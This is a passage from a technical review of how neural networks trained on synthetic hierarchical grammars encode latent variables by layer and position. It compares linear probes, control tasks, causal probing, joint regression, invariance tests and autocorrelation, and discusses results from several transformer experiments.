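The arguments so far don't explain why the codes should be linear. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) summarises the early finding that networks trained to classify RHM sentences encode higher-level latent variables closer to the output. That finding rests on synonym-swapping experiments, which showed that the networks treat synonyms alike but didn't test whether a linear function can recover the latent variable.

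When a vector depends on only one latent variable, treating synonyms alike is nearly enough to make that variable linearly readable. A variable with 32 possible values produces at most 32 different vectors, which in 768 dimensions will almost always be linearly independent unless something forces them into a special arrangement. A linear function can then assign any output to each value. Cagnetta and Acevedo make a similar point about short openings. Their grammar allows only 32 one-token and 256 two-token openings, so even a randomly initialised layer makes every function of them linearly readable. In the ideal pattern, positions 2, 4 and 8 contain a single variable after layer 3, so linear readability there is weak evidence about how the network stores variables in general.

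Position 7 is harder because q₁, p₃ and x₇ have more than 10,000 legal combinations, far more than the 768 dimensions available. If the network gave each combination its own unrelated vector, a wide enough next layer could still tell the combinations apart, but a linear regression would recover only a small part of the variation in q₁. A linear readout at position 7 requires something closer to a sum of separate contributions from q₁, p₃ and x₇. Both formats treat synonyms alike, so the correlation argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

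The transformer's output step is one possible source of linearity. The model computes a score for every possible next token as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final vector, then converts the scores to probabilities. In a model with the best possible loss, the logarithms of the correct probabilities must therefore be linear functions of the final vector, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. This doesn't guarantee that the latent variables behind the prediction are also represented linearly, because the probability of a token is a sum over the hidden symbols that could produce it, and the logarithm of such a sum doesn't generally split into a separate contribution from each latent variable. The constraint also applies directly only to the last layer, while the ideal pattern concerns earlier ones.

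### A proof for convolutional networks

Ren and colleagues come closest to deriving a readable code from training. Each layer of their convolutional network has a fixed nonlinear map followed by a trained linear map. The fixed map applies many random sine and cosine functions to a group of children, which makes the vectors for different groups nearly orthogonal. Any function of the group, including the identity of its parent, is then nearly linear in these vectors. The trained map produces the label probabilities, which are the same for synonyms.

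The outputs form one tight cluster per parent symbol, and the next layer takes these clusters as input. The proof shows that if the clusters at one level are tight enough compared with the gaps between them, the clusters one level up are too. The precision required at a level depends only logarithmically on the precision required at the level above, so errors don't build up with depth. The network's width and the number of training steps are polynomial in m^L and in quantities such as v, s and L.

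The theorem assumes a gap between the label probabilities of non-synonyms. For groups whose parent is at level h, this gap is proportional to m^(−(L−h+1)/2), so the guaranteed gap grows by a factor of √m per level, and the clusters for level-1 symbols are the closest together. The gap ensures that different parents have different codes, but the codes may still be linearly dependent. A linear probe on a layer's output could therefore fail to isolate some symbols, even though the fixed map in the next layer would separate them.

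In this network, level h appears at layer h only because the architecture matches the tree and each layer learns separately to predict the label. Ren and colleagues suggest viewing this setup as a residual link from each layer to the output. The theorem doesn't show that the intermediate codes would take the same form if all layers learned together.

### Transformers built by hand

Another approach is to choose a transformer's weights by hand so that it parses sentences. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) does this for transformers that see the whole sentence. The transformer runs the inside-outside algorithm and stores all the intermediate probabilities in its vectors. This algorithm calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to have generated each stretch of the sentence. The paper also proves that the algorithm achieves the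 best possible loss for predicting masked words.

The construction needs 2n − 1 layers for a sentence of n words. In the first half, layer ℓ handles all spans of ℓ + 1 words, so the layer number depends on the span's length, not its level in the tree. On an RHM with s = 2, variables at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 would first appear at layers 1, 3, 7 and 15. For a grammar of English with 1,600 hidden symbols and sentences of 25 words, the construction needs about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers, whereas BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads to 15 with an approximate version, but its F1, a measure of how accurately it recovers phrases, fell from 79% to 71%.

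Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, give a construction that does match layers to levels. It covers left-to-right transformers and grammars in which every tree has the same depth d, and it uses d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers. In each block, attention collects the children of a completed span from fixed positions. A feed-forward network with one hidden unit per rule then looks up the parent and writes it into a coordinate reserved for that level. Residual connections keep the lower levels available. After the last block, the vector contains the symbols that don't yet belong to a completed parent, the same symbols as in the last column of the table above. The remaining feed-forward layers work down the tree to find which tokens may come next.

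For a five-level RHM, this means five blocks and 32 feed-forward layers. The theorem guarantees that the model puts almost no probability on forbidden next tokens, but not that it gives the right probabilities to the permitted ones. It therefore covers an easier task than the one language models are trained on.

The construction also shows that whether a symbol is linearly readable can depend on the type of linear readout. Because the RHM has only one tree shape, each level gets a single coordinate, and the level's 32 symbols are 32 points on a line. A linear classifier can identify all of them by computing a separate score for each symbol and picking the highest. A linear regression trained to output 1 for one symbol and 0 for the others will do badly on most symbols, because a straight line can't peak at a point in the middle.

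Both constructions show that a transformer can store latent variables in an accessible form, but not that training produces weights that do this. The same level-3 variable is at layer 7 in one and layer 3 in the other. Nandakumar and colleagues leave open how ordinary training produces codes for grammatical structure. They expect trained networks to pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions, whereas their construction gives each level its own coordinate.

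## Ways to measure whether a latent variable is encoded

To test the predictions about layers and positions, we need to know which latent variables a trained network's activations contain. Researchers have used four measurements on RHM data: linear probes, a regression that fits every variable in the tree at once, tests that compare activations before and after a sentence is altered, and the correlation between activations at different positions. These can give different results for the same activation, so a claim that a network "encodes" a variable is hard to interpret without knowing which measurement was used.

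### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts e_Z, the list of v entries that marks the value of a variable Z, from the activation φ. With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, the best such probe recovers a share

R² = Tr(Cᵀ Σ_φ⁺ C) / Tr Σ_Z

of the variance of Z. Here C is the covariance between φ and e_Z, Σ_φ and Σ_Z are the covariance matrices of φ and e_Z, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, and Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix. An R² of 1 means that a linear function recovers Z perfectly.

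A probe detects any linear relationship with Z, including an indirect one. Suppose an activation encodes only the first token of a sentence in the small grammar. If that token is 1, its parent is a or b with equal probability. If it is 2, the parent is b or c, and if it is 3, the parent is a or c. A probe can therefore predict the parent correctly half the time, compared with a third by guessing. Its R² is 1/4, even though the activation contains no information about the parent beyond what the token implies.

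The same thing happens in larger grammars. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that 11–23% of a parent's variance can be read out wherever their transformer encodes the parent's children. A formula for parent–child correlations in the 2025 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues implies that one child should account for about 1/m of the parent's variance, or 12.5% for m = 8, and two children for about twice as much. The measured range is therefore roughly what we would expect if the network had not computed the parent.

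A high R² also doesn't mean that the variable accounts for much of the activation's variance. In layer 3 of the same transformer, a probe can read one level-3 variable almost perfectly, although the variable's code accounts for less than about 10% of the variance. A regression can scale up a weak signal as much as necessary, so R² depends on whether the signal has its own directions, free of interference from the rest of the activation.

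Probes are least informative near the start of a sentence, where there are only 32 or 256 possible openings and even a randomly initialised layer makes every function of them linearly readable. Finding a linear function that takes chosen values on 256 vectors of 768 dimensions means solving 256 equations in 768 unknowns, which is always possible if the vectors are linearly independent. The chosen values could be the parents of the pairs or any other labelling of them. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't help, because the new sentences begin with the same 256 pairs. By position 4 there are 16,384 openings, so a random layer no longer guarantees perfect readability, but a probe on it can still recover part of any variable.

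### Untrained networks and control tasks

One check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) did this for English parts of speech, using ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained recurrent network that received the same word embeddings, so accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from training the second layer.

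They suspected that the probes were partly recognising individual words and memorising the usual part of speech for each. To measure this, they devised a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random part of speech that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

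A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real task almost unchanged. The linear probe's 71.2% on the control task shows that even linear probes can memorise a lot.

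Selectivity changed the comparison between layers too, which matters for testing the layer prediction:

| Linear probe on | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

The probe is more accurate on the first layer, but Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because word identity is easier to read there. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore not be the one that best represents the variable.

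The RHM has a natural control task. With v = 32 and m = 8, grouping the 256 legal pairs by their true parents gives 32 groups of eight. Randomly regrouping the same pairs into 32 different groups of eight gives the control labels. At position 2 of a random layer, a probe predicts both sets of labels perfectly, so the selectivity is zero, as it should be. If a trained layer has replaced the pair with its parent, a probe still predicts the true labels perfectly but recovers only about 12% of the variance of the control labels.

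Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because a trained layer might represent the parent clearly and also keep enough detail about the pair to make the random labels readable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a general form of this objection. Control tasks assume that success on random labels can only come from the probe, but the representation may supply the information that makes them easy. The paper's own method, which extracts a property by prompting the model, reached 74.5% on a control task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property, but low selectivity as inconclusive.

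Even high selectivity rules out only the shortcut the control was designed to catch. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position in the reasoning alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) than the second control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the RHM, the analogous shortcut is to predict a parent by reading its children.

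### A causal account of probing

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, asked what kind of comparison would show that the language model itself had learned something. The process that generates the data affects a probe's accuracy in three ways, by producing the text that trains the language model, the labels that train the probe, and the labels that test the probe. Only the first effect is of interest.

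Let acc(M₀, M₁) be the accuracy when the language model trains on text from process M₀ and the probe trains and is tested on labels from process M₁. The effect of interest is

NIE = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

where M is the true process, M′ is an alternative, and NIE stands for "necessary indirect effect". Measuring this directly means training a second language model on M′, which is too expensive for large models.

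Jin and Rinard found a way to avoid the second training run. They call M′ a valid baseline if it satisfies two conditions:

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

These say that M′ is at least as easy to probe as M, both when the model has trained on the process being probed and when it has trained on the other one. Replacing acc(M′, M) in the formula for the NIE with the larger acc(M, M′) can only lower the result, so

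NIE ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

We can compute the right-hand side with one language model and two probes. If that side is positive, the model's training on M contributed to the probe's success. The other condition guarantees the same conclusion with M and M′ swapped, so the result doesn't depend on which process we call the baseline.

They tested the method on a transformer with 350 million parameters that had learned to write programs for a robot on a grid. The latent variables were the robot's intermediate states, such as its position and direction. For M′, they permuted the meanings of three commands, so that "turn right" meant "turn left", for example. Probes with one and two hidden layers were about 52% and 58% accurate at points in a program where the training data never showed the state, and about 48% and 51% accurate where it sometimes did. Subtracting the baseline reversed the order,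 leaving about 4 and 7 points where the state was never shown and 12 and 15 where it sometimes was. The higher raw accuracy where the state was never shown had mostly come from the probe's task being easier there.

A poorly chosen baseline can hide a real effect. When M′ swapped only left and right turns, the difference was noise around zero, because the robot's new path was usually a mirror image of the old one and the labels hardly changed. Jin and Rinard therefore treat a positive result from one valid baseline as sufficient support for the hypothesis, and don't count a null result against it.

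They also argue that control tasks can give biased estimates, and that their own method is hard to apply to natural language because it requires knowing what the text would have looked like under different rules. Nobody can say, for example, what English would be like if "dog" were an adverb. The RHM avoids this problem because another random draw of the rules gives a different grammar of the same kind. Neither draw is easier on average, so the two conditions should also hold on average.

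### Fitting all the variables at once

Cagnetta and Acevedo's joint regression goes in the opposite direction from a probe. It predicts the activation from the variables, and it uses all of them together. For each layer and position, it fits the sum of codes introduced earlier,

φ = Σ_Z A_Z e_Z + ε

by least squares, with all 63 variables in the tree included. Together, the vectors in A_Z are the code of Z, and the strength of the code is

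S_Z = Tr(A_Z Σ_Z A_Zᵀ) / Tr Σ_φ

which is the variance of A_Z e_Z as a share of the activation's total variance.

A standard theorem about regression shows that we get the same code A_Z if we first predict e_Z from all the other variables and then regress φ on the residual, the part that this prediction misses. In the earlier example, where the activation encodes only the first token, the parent's residual is uncorrelated with every function of that token, and therefore with the whole activation. So the parent's code is exactly zero, even though a probe predicts the parent from the activation better than chance.

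The regression can separate the variables' contributions only if no variable can be written as a sum of separate functions of the others. The small grammar violates this condition, because adding a score for each of the two children puts the parents in order. The same signal could then be attributed to the children or to the parent, with no way to tell from the data which is right. This ambiguity doesn't arise with v = 32 and m = 8.

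A variable can be present in the activation even if its code is small or zero. If the network gives every combination of two variables its own unrelated vector, most of the information is in the residual ε. In the last layer of Cagnetta and Acevedo's transformer, the residual reaches 67% of the variance at one position. When the code is small and the residual is large, the variable may therefore be either absent or stored in another format.

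Conversely, a variable can have a code before its value is available to the network. The causal mask prevents the vector at position 3 from depending on the fourth token, but the regression still finds a small code for the token in that vector. The vector contains a prediction that depends jointly on several earlier variables, and the fourth token correlates with this prediction more than any sum of single-variable functions would imply. Cagnetta and Acevedo interpret such codes as predictions of unseen variables.

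The strengths don't necessarily add up to the total that the regression explains, because the variables are correlated. At one position, the strengths sum to about 80%, while the codes together explain about 72%.

With 2,016 coefficients for every dimension of the activation, the regression can also fit noise. Cagnetta and Acevedo used 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) sentences, enough to reduce the spurious strength of a variable that isn't encoded to about 0.0001 of the residual variance. They also repeated the fit on 2¹⁶ sentences and reported only strengths that changed by less than a factor of two between the fits, because a strength due purely to noise would shrink by a factor of four with the larger sample. Even with these checks, the main practical limit is that the method needs the complete list of latent variables and their values. If a variable is missing from the list, the regression can attribute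 its effect to others that correlate with it.

### Changing the sentence

Invariance tests alter one part of the tree, generate the new tokens, and measure how far the activation moves. In the 2023 paper, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every group of children at a chosen level with a random synonym and calculated

sensitivity = average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

where f is the activation of a layer, x′ is the altered version of sentence x, and y is an unrelated sentence. A sensitivity of 0 means that the layer treats synonyms exactly alike. At 1, swapping synonyms has as much effect as replacing the whole sentence.

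Treating synonyms alike is not enough to show that the layer encodes their parent, because a layer that ignores its input would pass too. In the 2025 paper, Cagnetta and colleagues therefore used two kinds of change. One replaces a hidden variable with a random symbol and regenerates its span, and the other keeps the variable and redraws only the rule that expands it. They compared activations using

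q = average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)

where ĥ is the activation after standardisation, so q is 1 if the change has no effect. The two results need to be read together:

| Effect of replacing the variable | Effect of redrawing its rule | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The activation hardly depends on the span |
| Large | Small | The activation depends on the variable but not on how it was expanded |
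| Large | Large | The activation depends on details of the span, and may encode the variable as well |

The last row is a real limitation, because a vector that contains both a parent and its children fails the test for the parent even if a probe can read the parent perfectly. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* applied a version of the test to a U-Net, a network that first compresses its input and then expands it again, and found that sensitivity to low-level symbols returned in the layers closer to the output. The network needs low-level details to produce its output, so this result doesn't mean that those layers had lost the higher levels.

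The tests can also miss weakly encoded variables. If an activation is a sum of independent codes, replacing one variable with an independent draw lowers q by the fraction of the variance that variable's code accounts for. Replacing a level-3 variable whose code accounts for 10% of the variance would lower q only from 1 to 0.9, even if the variable is easy to read from the activation.

Absolute values of q are hard to compare, because some changes affect more tokens than others. In an untrained transformer, q starts at a different value for each change, so its movement away from that starting point is more informative than the value itself. Replacing a variable, unlike redrawing its rule, also usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. With f = 0.25, about three in four replacements create a group of siblings that the grammar forbids, so part of the change in the activation may be a response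 to that error.

Finally, these tests don't examine the format of the code, so a linear probe may be unable to read a variable that passes them.

### Correlations between positions

The fourth measurement doesn't need the values of the latent variables. Cagnetta and Acevedo define the autocorrelation of a layer as

c(τ) = average of φ_(T−τ) · φ_T

where φ_T is the activation at a reference position T, φ_(T−τ) is the activation τ tokens earlier, and both have mean zero and average squared length 1. If the activations were lists marking which token occurs at each position, c(τ) would measure how often the same token occurs at both positions, beyond what chance predicts. For hidden layers, it measures something similar about whatever variables the activations encode.

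Substituting the joint regression into this definition splits c(τ) into a contribution from the codes and one from the residuals. The contribution from the codes includes a term for each variable present at both positions. If a variable's code has strengths S and S′ at the two positions and points in the same directions at both, its term is √(SS′). For example, a code that takes up 1% of the variance at one position and all of it at the other contributes 0.1. Autocorrelation is therefore a sensitive test of the persistence prediction. If the network keeps a variable until its parent's span closes, the variable should raise c(τ) up to that distance, and c(τ) should drop beyond it.

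However, a network need not encode a variable in the same directions at every position. If the directions change, the variable can persist without contributing to c(τ). Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest comparing c(τ) with measures based on the full covariance matrix between the two activations, which would also detect a variable whose directions change.

Autocorrelation can also appear without any persistent latent variable. An untrained transformer has almost uniform attention, so each layer adds roughly the average of the preceding context to every position. Two positions then share much of this average. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's untrained transformer, c(τ) was the same at every lag and grew from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4, hundreds of times the sampling noise. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence for latent variables, and drops at the ends of spans are much stronger evidence.

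Pairs of different variables can also produce autocorrelation if the variables are correlated and their codes overlap. In layer 2 of the trained network, such pairs account for nearly all of c(τ) at a lag of two tokens, although the value is tiny. In real text, information shared by a whole passage and a few enormous activations also affect the curve, so researchers have to subtract or limit them before interpreting it.

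### Whether the network uses the variable

Probes, the joint regression, invariance tests and autocorrelation can all give a positive result for a variable that the rest of the network ignores. The leftover messages in Doshi and colleagues' theoretical network are an example, because they remain in the vector after the network no longer needs them. Invariance tests intervene on the sentence, so they show what an activation depends on, but not whether it affects later computation. Jin and Rinard's comparison shows that training put the information there, but not that the network uses it.

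To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of intervention with probes. Their transformers received the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to report the node a given number of steps from a starting point. Some were looped, meaning they applied the same block of layers several times. Linear probes showed the intermediate nodes appearing one after another in the looped models. Each probe's score was its accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. A probe can't learn anything from shuffled labels that helps on new prompts, so this control mainly subtracts chance accuracy and is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's.

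The researchers then ran a looped model partway, replaced its activations at the answer position with those from a prompt that had the same cycle but a different starting node, and ran the remaining iterations. They used an untrained model as the control and concluded that the trained model relied on the intermediate states for its answer. But replacing a whole vector also changes any information in it that the probe doesn't read. The RHM allows a narrower test, in which researchers replace only the code of one latent variable and compare the model's new predictions with the exact probabilities for the new symbol.

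## Transformers trained on grammars with a fixed tree

Researchers have looked for latent variables inside several networks trained on grammars with a fixed tree. Most of these experiments can test only one or two of the four predictions, because they examine a single layer or use a network without a causal mask. The exception is Cagnetta and Acevedo's map of one small transformer, which covers every layer and position.

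### Swapping synonyms

The earliest evidence about layers comes from convolutional networks that read a whole sentence and predict its root. In the 2023 paper, Cagnetta and colleagues gave these networks one more layer than the grammar had levels, then swapped synonyms at each level in turn. With L = 3, v = m = 8 and s = 2, the activations from layer h + 1 onwards no longer responded to swaps among the groups that a level-h variable can produce.

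This sequence matches the layer prediction, but occurs one layer late. The delay probably arises because each layer of these networks is one linear map followed by a nonlinearity, and a single linear map generally can't give all synonyms the same score. The feed-forward network in a transformer layer has two linear maps with a nonlinearity between them, so it could merge synonyms within one layer.

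The second layer's sensitivity curves for different vocabularies and depths fell onto a single curve when the researchers divided the training set size by n_c m^L, the predicted data requirement.

In the 2025 paper, Cagnetta and colleagues tracked transformers during training on last-token prediction. They used grammars with L = 4, v = 24 and m = 6, and averaged the results over eight of them. At each level, they either replaced the variable just before the last one or redrew its rule, and measured how similar the last layer's activations were before and after the change.

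At the first sharp drop in the loss, the similarity rose to almost 1 for every change except replacing the second-to-last token, so the model was relying on that token and ignoring the rest of the sentence. As training went on, replacing a hidden variable began to change the activations, first at level 1 and then at each higher level. Redrawing a variable's rule also changed the activations for a while, but the similarity then returned to nearly 1. This suggests that the model starts to use the tokens in a span slightly before it learns to treat synonyms alike.

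These curves confirm the order prediction inside the network, whereas the loss alone shows only that the transformers' predictions improved in steps. The curves don't test the layer prediction, because they cover only the last layer. The transformers also had no feed-forward networks, so attention must have performed the nonlinear step that combines children into a parent.

### Removing the top of the tree

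A probe can predict a variable that the network never learned, for example by inferring it from the variable's children. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* by removing the upper levels of the tree from the training data.

Their grammar has four levels, uses four symbols and generates sequences of 16 tokens. All 16 pairs of symbols are legal, so f = 1, but the rules have unequal probabilities, which creates the correlations that an RHM with f = 1 lacks. To filter the data at a chosen level, the program draws each symbol at that level independently given the root, with the same probabilities as in the full grammar, and then expands the symbols as usual. For example, filtering at level 2 gives four blocks of four tokens, each with its normal internal structure, that are linked only through the root.

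The researchers trained four-layer transformers without a causal mask to fill in one masked token per sentence. The models' predicted probabilities closely matched the exact ones from belief propagation. During training on the full grammar, the predictions first resembled the exact probabilities for heavily filtered trees, then those for trees with more and more levels intact. This supports the predicted order of learning in a grammar where correlations between tokens don't decrease in regular steps as they do in the RHM.

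Transformers trained to predict the root went through a similar sequence, but in about ten passes over the data, compared with about a thousand when trained to predict masked tokens. This qualifies the earlier finding that label-trained networks learn all levels together. That finding came from comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, while Garnier-Brun and colleagues followed one network's predictions during training. Levels can require the same amount of data and still be learned one after another within a training run.

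To test the layer prediction, they froze a trained network and fitted a separate classifier for each layer and level to predict a token's ancestor at that level from the token's vector alone. Accuracy was high for ancestors up to the level that matched the layer, and fell for higher ones. The same pattern appeared, with somewhat lower accuracy, when they fitted the classifiers on only the first and last positions and tested them on all 16.

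The classifiers had a hidden layer of 64 units, so they show when a token's vector contains enough information to identify the ancestor, but not when the ancestor becomes linearly readable. The drop in accuracy above the matching level is still informative, because even a nonlinear classifier can't identify an ancestor if attention hasn't yet brought in information from the rest of its span.

I think the filtered models provide the most convincing control in any of these experiments. On sentences from the full grammar, probes of the last layer recovered ancestors accurately only up to level 2 in a model trained on data filtered at level 2, and recovered only the tokens' parents in one trained on data filtered at level 1. The probes, architecture and test sentences were the same in each case, so the difference must come from what the models had learned.

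However, this grammar does not strictly require the predicted number of layers. Networks with fewer than four layers also reached the best possible accuracy on root classification. A three-layer network needed about as much data as a four-layer one, and only the one-layer network was clearly inefficient. Skipping a level is easy here because a level-2 span has only 256 possible strings and the feed-forward networks have 2,048 hidden units.

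Garnier-Brun and colleagues also hand-built a transformer that predicts masked tokens using one layer per level of the tree. It stores extra information on the way up, so it doesn't need a separate pass back down. For this grammar, it needs vectors of only 28 numbers, so the solution would easily fit in the trained networks, whose vectors had 128.

### From local patterns to a summary

The position prediction concerns left-to-right models. In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) trained such models on sentences from probabilistic grammars. The models' predictions closely matched the grammars' true next-token probabilities. Probes showed that early layers accumulate local patterns and later layers combine them into a compact summary for predicting the next token.

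They also constructed a transformer that parses sentences from grammars with two children per symbol, and its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sentence length. In a balanced tree with s = 2, the number of levels is the base-2 logarithm of the sentence length, so the transformer uses a fixed number of layers per level. Nandakumar and colleagues also obtained logarithmic scaling, whereas the construction by Zhao and colleagues would need 63 layers for a 32-token sentence.

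The trained models' predictions and internal representations closely resembled those of the logarithmic construction. This makes it more plausible that training finds a level-by-level solution, which the constructions alone could not show. It also supports the predicted general progression across layers from short spans to long ones, but doesn't show how cleanly each variable appears at its own layer.

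### A map of every layer and position

Cagnetta and Acevedo's joint regression gives that detail for their five-layer transformer, trained on a five-level grammar with v = 32 and m = 8. After four passes over the training set, the model's loss was within 0.033 nats per sentence of the best possible value of about 68. (A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms.) The results come from one grammar and one training run, so some details may be accidents of that run.

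The table shows the largest codes at some of the first eight positions, as percentages of the activation's variance. As before, x stands for a token, p for a level-1 variable, q for a level-2 variable and r for a level-3 variable.

| Position | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p₁ 99 | p₁ 100 | p₁ 100 | p₁ 100 |
| 3 | x₃ 92, p₁ 5 | p₁ 49, x₃ 34 | p₁ 41, x₃ 34 | x₃ 13, p₁ 7, x₄ 6 |
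| 4 | p₂ 95 | q₁ 99 | q₁ 99 | q₁ 99 |
| 5 | x₅ 100 | x₅ 100 | q₁ 70, x₅ 27 | x₅ 57, q₁ 4 |
| 7 | x₇ 92, p₃ 5 | p₃ 43, x₇ 40 | x₇ 28, p₃ 25, q₁ 16 | x₈ 18, x₇ 7, p₃ 2 |
| 8 | p₄ 92, x₈ 5 | q₂ 79 | r₁ 83, q₂ 10 | r₁ 84, q₂ 7 |

In the first three layers, the largest codes in every cell belong to exactly the variables in the ideal pattern. This is good evidence for the layer and position predictions at levels 1 to 3, and a much stronger result than linear readability, which even a random layer can provide at position 2. At position 4, there are 16,384 possible openings, but after layer 2 nearly all the variance depends only on which of its 32 values q₁ has. The vector contains almost no information about which of the 512 strings generated by q₁ occurred.

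The pattern in layer 1 repeats across the sentence. At positions 2, 6, 10 and so on, the parent of the completed pair accounts for 97.5–99.1% of the variance. At multiples of four, it accounts for 89–95%, and the current token accounts for another 2–7%. In layer 2, the level-2 variable accounts for 98–99% of the variance at positions 4, 12, 20 and 28. It accounts for only 70–79% at positions 8, 16 and 24, where traces of other variables from the completed eight-token span remain.

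The persistence prediction also fits well at these levels. In layer 2, the code for p₁ is still present at position 3 and almost gone at position 4, where its parent's span ends. In layer 3, q₁ falls from 99% at position 4 to 70%, 36% and 16% at the next three positions, and to about 1% at position 8. This fading is consistent with the ideal pattern, which specifies which variables should be present but not how strong their codes should be.

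It is less clear whether the network erases old codes. The code for p₂ at position 4 falls from 95% of the variance in layer 1 to 0.4% in layer 2. Layer 2 could have cancelled this code, or it could have added a much larger code for q₁, which would also reduce the share due to p₂. Either would have much the same effect on later layers, because each layer rescales its input before using it.

### The most abstract variables

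The match between layers and levels begins to weaken in layer 3. The level-3 variables r₁ and r₃, which summarise tokens 1–8 and 17–24, appear there as expected, with 83% and 90% of the variance at the ends of their spans. But r₁ also persists at positions 9 and 10, with 71% and 42%, although in the ideal pattern it doesn't spread to later positions until layer 4. The level-4 variable for tokens 1–16 is also encoded at positions 12 to 15, with 4–12% of the variance, before its span is complete.

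After layer 4, the level-4 variable whose span ends at position 16 should be the only one left at that position, but its code there is only 7.5%. The two largest codes there belong to the level-2 variables for tokens 9–12 (22%) and 13–16 (29%). The level-4 code peaks at 31.5% in layer 5, at position 20. This is the only level-4 variable in the sentence that can be tested, because the input never contains the other one's full span.

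The network learned what the variable is for, even though its code for the variable is weak. A model that treated the two halves of the sentence as independent would have a loss log(1/f) = 1.39 nats per sentence above the optimum. This network is within 0.033 nats, so it must use almost all the information that the first half gives about the second.

Training may do little to produce a clean code at position 16 because the variable barely helps predict the next token there. That token is five rules below the root, and the RHM's correlation formula implies that knowing the level-4 variable improves the prediction by only about 0.0004 nats. The variable becomes more useful later, once other tokens have narrowed the possibilities in the second half, and the network could gather the relevant information at those positions instead.

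Another possible explanation for the weak level-4 code is that the network has too few layers. The shortcut that Doshi and colleagues describe would take six steps for a five-level grammar, and this network has five layers. Training a deeper network on the same grammar would help to distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the network doesn't need a level-4 code.

Levels 1 to 3 have clear starting layers, but level 4 does not, because its code appears faintly in layer 3, is still small in layer 4 and peaks in layer 5. The layer prediction is about linear readability, and even a small code can be perfectly readable, so the level-4 variable could still become readable at the predicted layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo don't report probe results for it.

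The root's largest code is 2.2%, in layer 5 at position 24. This is expected because a model trained on sentences alone can't learn the root.

### From summary to prediction

In the last two layers, the network increasingly encodes what comes next. In layer 4, the parent of the next pair accounts for 9–18% of the variance at positions 6, 14, 22 and 30. By layer 5, it accounts for 51% at position 30, compared with 8% for the parent of the pair that has just ended. At position 31, the unseen final token accounts for 31% and the current token for only 7%.

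These codes are guesses about unseen variables, so they don't contradict the position prediction, which concerns full readability. But because of them, a strong code isn't enough to show that the network has identified a variable, and the last layer is a poor place to look for a summary of the text so far.

The variance in layer 5 is also concentrated in far fewer directions, with an effective number of 6–25, compared with 250–460 in layers 1 to 4.

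### What a sum of codes leaves out

The joint regression leaves a residual that no sum of single-variable codes can express. In layer 1, this residual is at most about 2% of the variance. In layer 3, it is at most 5% where a single variable dominates and up to about 45% where variables from several levels are present. It is 30–50% for most positions in layer 4 and reaches 67% at position 3 in layer 5.

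Position 7 is a useful test of whether the codes are additive, because q₁, p₃ and x₇ have more than 10,000 legal combinations. If the network gave each combination an unrelated vector, a sum of separate codes would account for only about 1% of the variance. In layer 3, such a sum accounts for about 74%. The network therefore uses something close to separate linear codes there, although the theory of data requirements does not imply that it must.

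The task partly explains the high residual in the last layer. After three tokens, the probability of each possible fourth token depends jointly on p₁ and x₃, because x₃ limits which pairs can occur and p₁ limits which parents those pairs can have. The final vector has to encode the logarithms of these probabilities linearly, and these logarithms generally don't split into separate contributions from p₁ and x₃.

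The residual therefore can't be dismissed as noise. At position 31, the code of the level-4 variable for the first half accounts for less than 0.007% of the variance in layer 4 and at most a fraction of a percent in layer 5. Yet the loss on the final token is 0.156 nats, the best possible value, while a model that ignored the first half would have a loss of 0.201 nats. The final vector must reflect information from the first half, but combined with other variables in a prediction.

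This limits what linear methods can do in the later layers. A method that describes activations with one set of directions per latent variable can't account for more than a third of the variance at position 3 of layer 5. An intervention that replaces only one variable's code may leave behind a joint component that still reflects the old value. This is less likely in layers 1 to 3, at positions where one code dominates.

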